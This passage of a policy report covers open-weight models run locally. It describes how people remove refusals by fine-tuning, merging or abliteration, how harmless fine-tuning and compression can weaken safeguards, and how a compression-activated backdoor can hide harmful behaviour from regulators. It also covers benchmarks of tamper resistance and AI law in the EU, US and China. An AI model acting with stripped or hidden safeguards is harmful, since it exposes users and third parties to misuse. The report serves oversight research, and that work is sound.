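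In June Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Claude had been used in the strike, and he replied that "we don't know exactly how these models were used". He also said that he thought a human had made the final decision, as Anthropic's principles require, and that the use had not broken the company's policies. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) objects that a company which doesn't know how its model was used cannot know whether anyone followed the principle. The objection is fair, because although Amodei may have had good reasons to trust the military's procedures, he could not check them against a record of this strike.

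The Pentagon may have such a record. In October, however, its inquiry was still unpublished and the role of AI unresolved, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The article also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school as a target. Even if that is right, Claude may not have been involved, because Maven runs several AI tools. Amnesty International USA reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee has backed a bill to limit the defence secretary's travel funds until he releases the investigation. The committee can apply this pressure because it knows who would hold the records.

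## Why tests done before release may not describe the model in use

Suppose Larch's developer reports that the model refused 97 of 100 harmful requests. That result holds for one configuration, meaning a particular set of weights running with particular instructions, filters and tools. The landlord's copy may differ in every part:

| Part | What the developer tested | What the landlord runs |
|---|---|---|
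| Weights | The original, at 16 bits per weight | A 4-bit copy without refusals |
| Instructions | The developer's standard ones | "Prefer applicants with steady incomes" |
| Filters | A guard model | None |
| Tools | None | An email account |

A hosting company's tests also cover only one configuration, but the company chooses what its customers get and can test again whenever it changes something. With a local model, the developer does the testing but the operator decides what to run.

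Even a copy with the original weights can do things that the developer's tests did not show. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers filtered information about biological threats out of a model's training data. The model knew little about the subject, but it could still answer questions about it when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. A developer that tested such a model without a web search tool could underestimate what it would do with one.

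Tse and colleagues conclude that a developer who releases weights has to assess a range of possible variants instead of a single system. They add that ordinary tests, in which someone grades a model's answers to prompts, give only a lower bound on how badly an altered copy could behave.

### Copies that people alter on purpose

Safety training mostly teaches a model to decline certain requests and leaves much of its knowledge in place. People can therefore remove the refusals without making the model much less capable. They do this by training the model further, editing its weights directly or merging it with an already altered model.

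Sokhansanj measured the effect in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025). He searched Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored" or "unfiltered", and had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts by 9 September 2025. He gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 of these models and to five unaltered ones. The prompts included requests for a phishing script aimed at elderly people and for interview questions that would screen out women. GPT-5 graded the answers. In a sample of 300, its judgement of whether the model had complied matched Sokhansanj's in 99.7 percent of cases.

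On average, the unaltered models complied fully or partly with 19.2 percent of the requests and the altered ones with 80.0 percent. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions, such as the phishing script, rose from almost zero to more than 75 percent. Size had no clear effect, and a model with 14 billion parameters ranked sixth of the 20, above several larger ones. The most compliant model was made by merging others. It refused less often than one of the models it was made from, so tests of that model would have understated the danger of the merged one.

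Sokhansanj did not pick the 20 models at random. He favoured large and recent models within each family, so the smallest has about 14 billion parameters, while the most common size in his collection is about 8 billion. The finding on size is also weak because it rests on 20 models from different families that people had altered in different ways. Only some of the 20 were altered versions of the five unaltered models, so part of the gap could come from differences between families. Those differences are unlikely to explain most of the gap, because even the most compliant unaltered model, a DeepSeek model, answered only 39 percent of the requests.

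The result also depends on which requests count as unsafe. Sokhansanj included requests that break Chinese rules, such as one for a poem in praise of Tibetan independence, and few regulators elsewhere would worry about a model that wrote it. The compliance rate measures how often a model answers, not how much its answers would help a criminal.

The main figure has changed once since the September 2025 preprint, which gave 74.1 percent for the altered models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) still cites that number. The numbers given here come from the October 2025 version of the journal article. Sokhansanj published a two-page correction to the article in January 2026, and readers who need exact figures will need both.

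A keyword search misses altered models that carry no label. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, instead traced each model back to the models and datasets it came from, and inferred that a model trained on a dataset known to be harmful probably had no safeguards. They identified 11,598 such models on Hugging Face and checked a random sample of 84, all of which lacked safeguards. But their definition is broader than Sokhansanj's because it includes models that never had safety training, such as the original Mistral 7B. The difference between the two totals is therefore not the number of models his search missed.

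Sokhansanj saw the growth in altered models slowing in mid-2025, but it soon sped up again. In May 2026 NPR counted over 6,000 models labelled "abliterated" on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024 (*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, on Michigan Public). 10a Labs found that people published about 89 newly altered models a month until November 2025, when a tool that automates the process came into use, and about 338 a month afterwards. By early March 2026 it had found 3,471 altered models and 8,164 compressed copies of them. An AI classifier sorted these repositories and nobody checked its accuracy, so the increase is more reliable than the exact totals.

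These models are still a small part of what people download. All the models in Sokhansanj's collection together had about 43 million recorded downloads, only slightly more than the 38 million for one popular original, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, though downloads are a poor guide to the number of users. Some people have good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Michigan Public mentions cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. Philipp Weidmann, who wrote the automated tool, objects that very few companies otherwise decide what is acceptable.

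### Safeguards that people lose by accident

Many operators alter a model without wanting to weaken its safeguards. When Amazon (2026) released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, it presented customisation with users' own data as one of the main attractions.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports this for two older models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, after training on maths problems, sentiment labelling or computer code. As few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model's safety, according to earlier studies that *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites. An operator who screens training data for harmful content will find nothing wrong with these examples.

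The effect of medical fine-tuning on safety varies from model to model. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) looked at models that developers had fine-tuned for medicine. Safety got worse in Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe and consistently improved in UltraMedical, while in MedGemma the result depended on the model's size. A hospital therefore has to test a model to find out whether medical training has made it safer or less safe.

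*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), which the National Research Council Canada produced for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, recommends fine-tuning a model several times and testing each result under the various settings a user can choose. It acknowledges that this may take a lot of computing power, and few small clinics or law firms are likely to do it. An organisation may instead download a version that someone else has fine-tuned. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) warns that the organisation may use this version without repeating the original safety training or knowing exactly how the supplier made it.

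Compression can also remove safeguards, and the usual checks may not reveal it. Someone who compresses a model will want to know whether it still writes well, and may assume that if it does, it is also still safe. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested this assumption on 45 compressed copies of six small models. In nine of the copies, answer quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest fall was in a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, whose quality score rose by more than eight points.

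The method of compression mattered more than the number of bits. Seven of the nine came from two 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, which accounted for only 11 of the 45 copies. The other two were in the format that llama.cpp uses, at 2 and 3 bits. At 4 bits or more in that format, refusals as scored by an AI judge never changed by more than three points, though one of the six 4-bit copies failed the wider safety checks. If the same pattern holds for larger models, compression alone may have done little to the landlord's copy of Larch. But Kadadekar tested no model above about 7 billion parameters and used only single questions in English.

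Other studies also report mixed results. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) found that 4-bit compression made a model deceive more often and comply with more unsafe requests, though it still followed explicit instructions well. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites research in which moderate compression preserved or even improved a model's trustworthiness, and notes that a compressed model can also become more likely to refuse.

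A malicious supplier could exploit the difference between a model's full-precision and compressed versions. Kadadekar cites work by Egashira and colleagues showing that compression can activate harmful behaviour that is suppressed at full precision. A regulator who tested only the full-precision version could therefore approve a model that becomes harmful when compressed to run on a laptop.

### Tests that alter the model first

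A developer can prepare for some of this by testing altered versions before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used the same approach on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They applied nine kinds of alteration, including fine-tuning on harmless data and deliberate attacks, and tried each with many settings. They picked the most harmful version that had lost no more than 10 percent of its score on a test of general ability. This limit excluded versions that agree to everything but are too damaged to help anyone.

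For every model, at least one alteration largely defeated its safeguards. On a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests, each model's worst altered version scored above 0.74. This was also true of five models that other researchers had trained to resist attacks or alteration.

Of the ten popular model families that Casper and colleagues checked, only gpt-oss came with a report of such tests. The developers of six families mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, some in no more than three sentences, and no developer mentioned training a model to resist alteration.

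Expectations that developers will run such tests may be rising. Z.ai's documentation for GLM-4.5, released in 2025, was among those that did not mention them. A framework that Z.ai has since written with Concordia AI says that they "should be treated as a necessary step for open-weight release" (Tse et al.). Z.ai's future model reports will show whether it follows this advice.

Even a developer that tests altered versions finds only the worst behaviour its own staff can produce in the time available. Outsiders can keep trying to produce worse behaviour for years, with methods nobody had thought of at release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously. Casper and colleagues note that most such research has tested fine-tuning, although merging and compression can also impair safety. They also warn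 that a little extra training sometimes makes a model much more capable than its advertised scores suggest.

A good result is still useful, because if a developer tries hard to make a model dangerous in some respect and fails, most operators are unlikely to do so by accident. But these tests usually cover severe misuse, such as help with biological weapons, and a developer who finds none still knows little about whether a fine-tuned copy will treat rental applicants fairly.

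### Safeguards built into the weights

Since an operator can switch off any filter outside the model, some researchers try to build safeguards into the weights, so that every copy has them.

One approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Someone who wants the model to explain how to make a pathogen then has to teach it the subject, whereas a model that has already learned it but refuses to explain needs only a little retraining. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites an experiment in which filtering out text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning the subject through fine-tuning as the methods developers apply after training did.

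Casper and colleagues discuss a study by O'Brien, one of their co-authors, and others that filtered a model's training documents. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. The resulting safeguard withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment of the weights. That is a good result by the field's standards, but Casper and colleagues note that an attack of this length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training material may be harder for an attacker, but nobody yet knows how much of an obstacle that is.

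Filtering does not always work. One version that researchers tried on gpt-oss had no useful effect. Existing studies suggest that filtering works best for whole fields of science or engineering, and poorly for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxic language. It may also be hard to apply to hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. An operator can also sometimes supply the missing knowledge along with the question, as the textbook experiment showed.

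The other approach, training a finished model so that later alterations fail or ruin it, has worked much less well. Inventors of such methods often report that a model withstood harmful fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. But Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack the same kinds of defences, the best last only several hundred steps, and many fail within dozens. Methods that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent. *TamperBench* also found that all five of the specially trained models it tested failed.

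Hossain and colleagues also explain that some defences require control over fine-tuning. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers can mix safety examples into their training data or repair the model afterwards. The developer of an open-weight model cannot use these defences because it has no control over how others fine-tune the model.

If filtering keeps working as models grow, a government would have less need to know who is running a filtered model, at least for preventing harm from biological weapons. The protection would also cover hobbyists' private copies that regulators never find. But filtering can't prevent a model from losing its refusals when a clinic trains it on harmless notes, or from giving lower scores to applicants with foreign names. Harms like these require testing the configuration people use, which usually only the operator can do with a local model.

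## What the law requires, and of whom

Most AI laws place their main duties on parties such as the company that trained the model or a company that offers an AI service to the public, rather than on whoever runs a model locally.

| Law | What triggers a duty | Who bears it | What they must record or report | On a private machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models | Offering a general-purpose model in the EU | The developer | Copyright policy and training-data summary, plus technical documentation for most closed models | No duty for the user |
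| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk uses (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Using AI for a listed purpose or in certain regulated products | Whoever built the system and whoever operates it | Logs, monitoring results, serious incidents | Same duties for an organisation, none for purely personal use |
| California's SB 53 | Training a very large model | The developer | Risk summaries, critical safety incidents | No duty for the user |
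| New York's RAISE Act | Developing a very large model | The developer | Registration, risk summaries, safety incidents | No duty for the user |
| China's rules on generative AI | Offering a service to the public | The service provider | Algorithm filing, security assessment, labels on output | Mostly outside the rules |

Only the EU's high-risk rules give ordinary operators substantial duties, and those rules do not apply yet.

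### What the EU requires of a model's developer

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats models and systems separately. A model is roughly the weights, and a system is what someone builds around them, such as a chat program with instructions and tools. Whoever develops either one and offers it under their own name is its provider. The Act calls an operator a "deployer".

A developer's duties begin when it places a general-purpose model on the EU market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this means first supplying the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A company that gives away its model's weights can therefore be a provider, wherever it is based.

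Since 2 August 2025, providers have had to draw up technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. For models that were on the market before these duties began, the Commission gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply.

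Article 53, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, exempts providers of open-source models from drawing up the documentation and from informing other companies. To qualify, the developer must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, and must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. A company that publishes weights but forbids modifying them does not qualify. Providers that qualify must still produce the copyright policy and the training-data summary, but a regulator can learn little about safety from either.

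The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, meaning those that could do harm on a very large scale. Sokhansanj lists the extra duties of their providers, which include evaluating the model, attacking it to find weaknesses, reducing the risks and reporting to the authorities. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, although it also has broader criteria. A common rule of thumb gives the number of operations:

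operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Larch, which has 30 billion parameters, would pass the threshold only after training on about 56 trillion tokens. For a mixture-of-experts model, the rule counts only the parameters in use at one time, so OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B would need more than 300 trillion tokens. The heaviest duties therefore apply mostly to models too large for a laptop.

Providers of these largest models must also report serious incidents, but a developer whose model runs on other people's machines may never hear of them. The Act does not require any developer to record who downloads its weights.

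### When altering a model makes someone a provider

A person who alters a model can become the provider of a new one, but few will. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that this happens when the alteration uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The hobbyist who removed Larch's refusals trained it on only a few hundred examples. By the rule of thumb above, reaching the threshold would have taken about a third as much text as Larch's developer used.

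Sokhansanj cites researchers who almost completely removed the safeguards from models with up to 70 billion parameters for under $200. A threshold based on computing power therefore misses some of the changes that matter most for safety.

According to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who must ensure that a smaller alteration complies with the law. Orrick argues that this could undermine the Act's aim of transparency, because possibly nobody has to update the model's documentation. A hobbyist who shares a model for fun may be outside the rules anyway, since this is arguably not a commercial activity.

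For high-risk systems, purpose matters more than computing power. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a person becomes the provider of a high-risk system by

- putting their own name on one that is already in use or on the market;
- substantially modifying one;
- giving another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

A recruiter who turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants would take on a provider's duties, even without changing the model's weights.

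The original provider is then no longer responsible for that system, but it has to give the new provider documentation, information about known faults and technical access for testing. It can avoid these obligations by stating clearly that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A developer of an open-weight model could easily put such a statement in its licence.

Anyone who supplies a model for a high-risk system must also make a written agreement with that system's provider. The Act exempts suppliers of open-source tools, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. An open-weight developer could therefore be required to make an agreement with a company it has never heard of. Since the amendments of July 2026, the Act has listed breaches of these duties to cooperate among those that can lead to fines.

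Much depends on what counts as a substantial modification. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the regulation think tank CERRE, reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on this and on how to divide responsibility between suppliers. The Act's definition covers changes that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affect the system's compliance or purpose. Fine-tuning a credit-scoring model on new customers' data might qualify, as might compressing it with a method that weakens its safeguards.

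### What operators of high-risk systems must record and report

A system can be high-risk because of its purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. A system can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if that product needs an outside body's assessment. Open-source systems are exempt from much of the Act, but not from the high-risk rules. Choosing tenants is not among the Commission's examples, so the landlord's copy of Larch may fall outside these rules unless it scores applicants' creditworthiness.

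An organisation cannot avoid the rules by running a model on its own server. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, defines putting a system into service to include supplying it "for own use". Kwon and Casper read this as covering AI that companies use only internally. A bank that builds a credit-scoring tool around Larch would therefore be both its provider and its operator.

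The European Commission's *Article 26* requires operators to follow the provider's instructions, have competent people oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. A hosting company may control some of the logs of a hosted service, but a bank with its own server controls all of them, so this duty covers more logs when the model is local. However, the bank does not have to send its logs to anyone routinely, and an authority has to know about the system before it can ask for them.

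The EU also has a public database of high-risk systems. Providers register the systems that serve a listed purpose, and public authorities register their use of them. A public authority is allowed to use such a system only if the provider has registered it. Private companies do not have to register their use, so a regulator could find a credit-scoring product in the database without learning which banks run it.

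Providers must also monitor their systems after sale by collecting and reviewing information about how they work in use. A company that hosts its own product can do this easily, but if the product runs on the customer's server and sends back no telemetry (usage data), the provider depends on what the customer reports. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for these monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

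The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

An operator that identifies such an incident must immediately tell the provider, then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products. If the operator cannot reach the provider, the reporting rules for providers apply to the operator. This fallback matters for open-weight models because the person who built a system may be known only by a username.

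According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the Commission's draft guidance requires the provider to report an incident immediately, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it, or two days in some urgent cases. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* adds that the first report can be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect the analysis. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report.

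These deadlines run from the moment the provider knows, which for a local system may be when a customer mentions the failure.

### Later dates, and systems the rules may never reach

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026 for listed purposes and from August 2027 for regulated products. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up authorities. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and the delay did not change those demands.

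Some systems may never come under the rules. If an organisation lawfully puts a high-risk system into service before the relevant date, the rules apply to it only after a significant change in its design. Suppose a bank starts scoring loan applicants with Larch in November 2027. It could continue for years without keeping the logs that the Act requires. Replacing Larch with a newer model in 2029 might count as a significant change and bring the whole system under the rules. That possibility would give the bank a reason to keep Larch even if the developer had published a fairer model.

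Systems intended for public authorities do not get this indefinite grace period. Their providers and operators must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design has changed.

### Personal use and the ban on "nudification"

The Act does not impose an operator's duties on people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who asks a local model about a rash does not have to keep a log or report to anyone. The exclusion depends on the purpose rather than the machine, so a self-employed accountant who runs a model on a laptop at home for clients' work is still an operator.

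Since 2 December 2026, the Digital Omnibus has prohibited AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Providers may not offer a system intended to make such material. They also may not offer one that foreseeably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards, if users can get the material without significant technical changes. A developer whose image model produces such material only after someone retrains the model may therefore be complying with the ban.

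The preamble to the Digital Omnibus treats hosted and downloadable systems differently. Providers that keep control of a system, for instance by offering it through a website, might be expected to follow up on misuse and report it. When people get around the safeguards of an open-source release, the provider's corrective measures only have to be reasonable given how it released the system.

The ban on use applies to deployers, and the definition of a deployer excludes personal use. A person who makes such images at home for private purposes therefore appears to be outside this ban, although criminal law may still apply. A criminal investigation does not depend on the AI Act's logs or reports.

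### California, New York and Washington

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and places additional duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Larch would have to train on more than 550 trillion tokens to be covered. A person counts as a developer under the law only if they use that much computing power themselves, so someone who slightly alters even the largest open-weight model is not covered.

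SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. These include deaths or injuries caused by a loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law places no duties on operators, whether they use a hosted model or a local one.

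New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to apply from 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it targets the developers of the largest models. Kwon and Casper noted in January 2026 that both laws cover internal use but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. The two laws differ little for people who run downloaded models.

The United States has no comparable federal statute. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about their training, safety tests and who held the weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In August 2026 the White House issued a framework for testing advanced models, but it reportedly exempts open-weight ones. If so, the framework does not make local use more visible.

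Congress has several proposals before it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from September 2025, has enforcement powers that would apply when a developer releases a system to outsiders. According to Kwon and Casper, the bill treats deployment as a single event, which suits open-weight models poorly because people keep modifying them after release. Another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft with no legal force.

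Three senators were also negotiating a bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on the talks. Under the bill, developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests, and nobody had published a text by 14 September.

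A power to block releases would matter more for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because nobody can recall weights once they are released. But Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with models advanced enough to be covered, and all three keep the weights of their leading models private. The draft would also override state AI laws, which could include the reporting duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported on 2 December that the Business Software Alliance had asked lawmakers to keep open-weight models available.

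### China

China regulates AI mainly through the services that companies offer to the public. Sokhansanj describes three sets of rules, which cover recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and, since August 2023, generative AI. Companies whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must file their algorithms with a government agency and pass a security assessment. They must also screen out illegal content, prevent discrimination and promote "socialist core values".

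Sokhansanj finds that these rules make little distinction between open-source and proprietary models. A Chinese company that downloads an open-weight model and builds a public chatbot on it therefore has duties much like those of a company that trained its own. Under the 2023 rules, the company offering the service is responsible for its content, so the government has someone to question even if the model's developer is abroad.

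The 2023 rules do not apply to companies and research institutions that use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A hospital could run a model for its own doctors without filing an algorithm under these rules, but a chatbot for patients might count as a public service. Someone who runs a model privately offers no service. Other Chinese laws, including those on data and illegal content, still apply to them.

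Labels could make some local use visible. Providers must mark synthetic content that might mislead the public, and nobody may remove the marks. The ban on removal extends the law to ordinary users, but it is hard to enforce. Sokhansanj points out that local AI tools can remove labels, or produce similar images without any.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act also requires providers to mark synthetic content. Sokhansanj cites this duty as Article 52, its number in the original proposal. Systems on the EU market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. A person who alters an image model at home could remove the marking function along with the model's other safeguards.

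### A clinic whose model gives dangerous advice

Suppose a private clinic downloads the hobbyist's version of Larch, trains it further on the clinic's notes and runs it on a server in the basement. Nurses use it to check drug doses. It recommends ten times the safe dose for a patient, a nurse follows the advice, and the patient ends up in intensive care.

If this happens in the EU in December 2026, the AI Act requires little of the clinic. The clinic has to help its staff learn about AI. If patients used the model themselves, it would also have to make sure they knew they were talking to a machine. The Act does not yet require the clinic to keep logs or report the overdose, though medical-device law or professional rules may.

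From 2 August 2028, the clinic's duties depend on whether its dose checker is high-risk. Software that guides treatment is often a medical device, and the dose checker would be high-risk if, like many such devices, it needed an outside body's assessment. But EU device law has lighter rules for devices that a health institution makes and uses itself, so the clinic could argue that its tool needs no outside assessment and is therefore not high-risk. It could also avoid the high-risk rules if it had lawfully started using the tool before August 2028 and had not significantly changed the design since.

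If the rules apply, the clinic is probably both provider and operator, because it built the system and put it into service for its own use. As operator, it must inform the market surveillance authority immediately and keep the logs. It must also suspend the tool if it has reason to think normal use is dangerous. As provider, it would report the patient's injury under medical-device law, because Article 73 of the AI Act requires incident reports on medical devices only for breaches of fundamental-rights duties.

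The hobbyist and Larch's developer may never find out. The clinic could write to the developer voluntarily, and the hobbyist probably has no legal duties.

More people would learn of the overdose if the clinic had bought a finished product and left it unaltered. The vendor would then be the provider, and the clinic would have to tell it about the incident first. The vendor could investigate, warn its other customers and send them a correction, even though the model ran on the customers' own servers. If the clinic substantially modified the product, it would become the provider in the vendor's place, but would probably lack the vendor's staff and knowledge.

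In California, SB 53 requires nothing of the clinic, because the clinic has not trained a very large model. The law would not cover Larch's developer either, unless training Larch took far more computing power than models of its size usually need. Even a covered developer would not have to report an overdose caused by bad advice, because a single overdose is not a critical safety incident under the law.

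Another Californian law, AB 3030, requires clinics to add a disclaimer to AI-generated messages that give patients clinical information, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message. This applies whether the model is hosted or local. But the law covers messages to patients, and here the model advised a nurse. The patient could still sue, and a court could order the clinic to hand over its logs, but SB 53 does not require the clinic to keep any.

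Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires anyone to warn the other clinics that downloaded the same version of Larch. An authority that heard about the overdose could publish a warning, but it would have no list of clinics to send it to.

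## What can be counted from outside: repositories, internet scans and traces of harm

No authority has a list of the clinics that run Larch, but anyone can look up how often people have downloaded it. Researchers can also scan the internet for machines that run models, or try to trace a harm back to the model behind it. None of these methods needs the operator's help, but each covers only part of local use.

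### What a download count records

Hugging Face counts downloads on its own servers. According to *Models Download Stats*, the site adds one to the total each time a program requests one of certain files in a repository, by default a small settings file. Requests for information about a file also count, even if the program doesn't fetch it. For models in the format that llama.cpp uses, the site counts every file, so a person who copies a whole repository offering Larch at six levels of compression adds six downloads.

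Public download counts do not separate people from programs. A company that loads Larch onto a new rented server every morning adds a download a day. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example from vLLM, a program for running models. Its developers test it automatically, and each test downloads OPT-125M, an old model that hardly anyone uses.

Other errors make the count too low. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, point out that even a large deployment can count as a single download, and that people also get models from other sites, such as China's ModelScope. Ollama also has its own model library. Among 1,643 programs on GitHub that use altered models, 10a Labs found that 43 percent mention Ollama in their instructions, while only 14 percent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

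Some counts are missing or unstable. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj could not obtain figures for 837 of the altered-model repositories he studied, about one in ten. In June 2026 a user reported on Hugging Face's forum that the all-time download total for DeepSeek V4 Pro had fallen from 6.69 million to 6.00 million in five days (*downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026)). A staff member replied that this was a known issue.

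Hugging Face has more detailed download data than it publishes. According to its *Publisher Analytics*, a business customer can buy a log of every request for its own models. The log gives the time of each request, the country, the region or city, and the software that made it, with a scrambled code in place of the user's account or network address. Larch's developer could use these codes to estimate how many people had downloaded the model, and a regulator could ask for that estimate. Neither would learn who those people were or whether they had run Larch.

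Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, used the site's internal records to count 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day. Their rankings also exclude downloads of any model more than a year old, because automated software makes so many of them. This filter also excludes some downloads by real people, such as a landlord who installs an old version of Larch.

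Download counts are more reliable for comparing models than for estimating the number of users. *Learning From the Best* (2026), which examines what makes models popular on Hugging Face, found that its main results hardly changed when it excluded models with extremely high counts. Lambert and Brand report that the other available usage data correlate strongly with downloads. Their main source of such data is OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hosted models, so the correlation provides little evidence about how much people use models on their own laptops.

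Alibaba's Qwen models lead on downloads, while DeepSeek's much larger models lead on OpenRouter. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or fewer had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models of six other developers combined. Models this small fit on a laptop, so local use may explain part of the difference. But small models are also the ones that automated tests download most, and nobody outside Hugging Face can tell how much of the difference comes from each.

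### A few accounts supply most of the altered models

A regulator that wants to follow altered models does not have to watch all of Hugging Face, which held over 2 million models in September 2025. A few of the 1,303 accounts in Sokhansanj's collection supplied most of the downloads:

| Accounts with the most downloads | Share of recorded downloads |
|---|---|
| Top 5 | 60.6% |
| Top 10 | 76.8% |
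| Top 20 | 85.8% |

The article's detailed results show that five accounts were responsible for over 60 percent of downloads. The largest, mradermacher, had 21.5 percent. The abstract mistakenly attributes the combined share to the "top 5%" of providers, which would be 65 accounts.

10a Labs later found that the people who remove refusals and those who compress and republish the results are mostly different. The first group has at least 1,055 members, 61 percent of whom published only one altered model. Republishing is much more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52 percent of the compressed copies. Mradermacher also takes requests in public, in about 3,000 discussions so far, so observers can see which models people request and which they receive.

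An oversight body could therefore follow twenty accounts, download and test most of the altered versions that matter, and tell the original developers what it found. It could also write to the account holders. Sokhansanj thinks such contact is realistic because supply is so concentrated, though he notes that some suppliers are publicly known and others only partly identifiable.

Trying to remove these suppliers would be less useful. The second-largest republisher in 10a Labs' data, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but anyone can compress the same originals again. Other people had made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 altered models, and those copies would remain if the 192 were deleted. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they identified had also spread to five other platforms. According to Michigan Public, the developer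 of the tool that automates the removal of refusals is already preparing to keep it available if platforms delete altered models. Pressure on the largest accounts could push them to sites that publish fewer statistics, where the regulator would see less.

### Oversight by the people who build and use open models

Sokhansanj wants the open-source community itself to watch for early signs of dangerous models. Projects that keep to agreed principles could earn a certificate, which would give other projects a reason to do the same. Developers would disclose risks voluntarily, perhaps in return for protection from liability, and their peers would review high-risk applications.

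He insists that the rules should come from the communities that develop and use the models. He warns that developers might see the monitoring as an abuse of their openness if a government imposed it, and that people who fear liability may continue their work in secret.

This could work well for a project that needs a good reputation to sell to hospitals. It is less likely to influence people who alter models because they object to refusals, since their community norms favor models that refuse less. Sokhansanj cites studies of open-source deepfake developers who believed that openness would limit the harm by teaching the public what the technology can do. He also acknowledges that openness can give developers false comfort, because they assume that someone downstream will deal with the risks.

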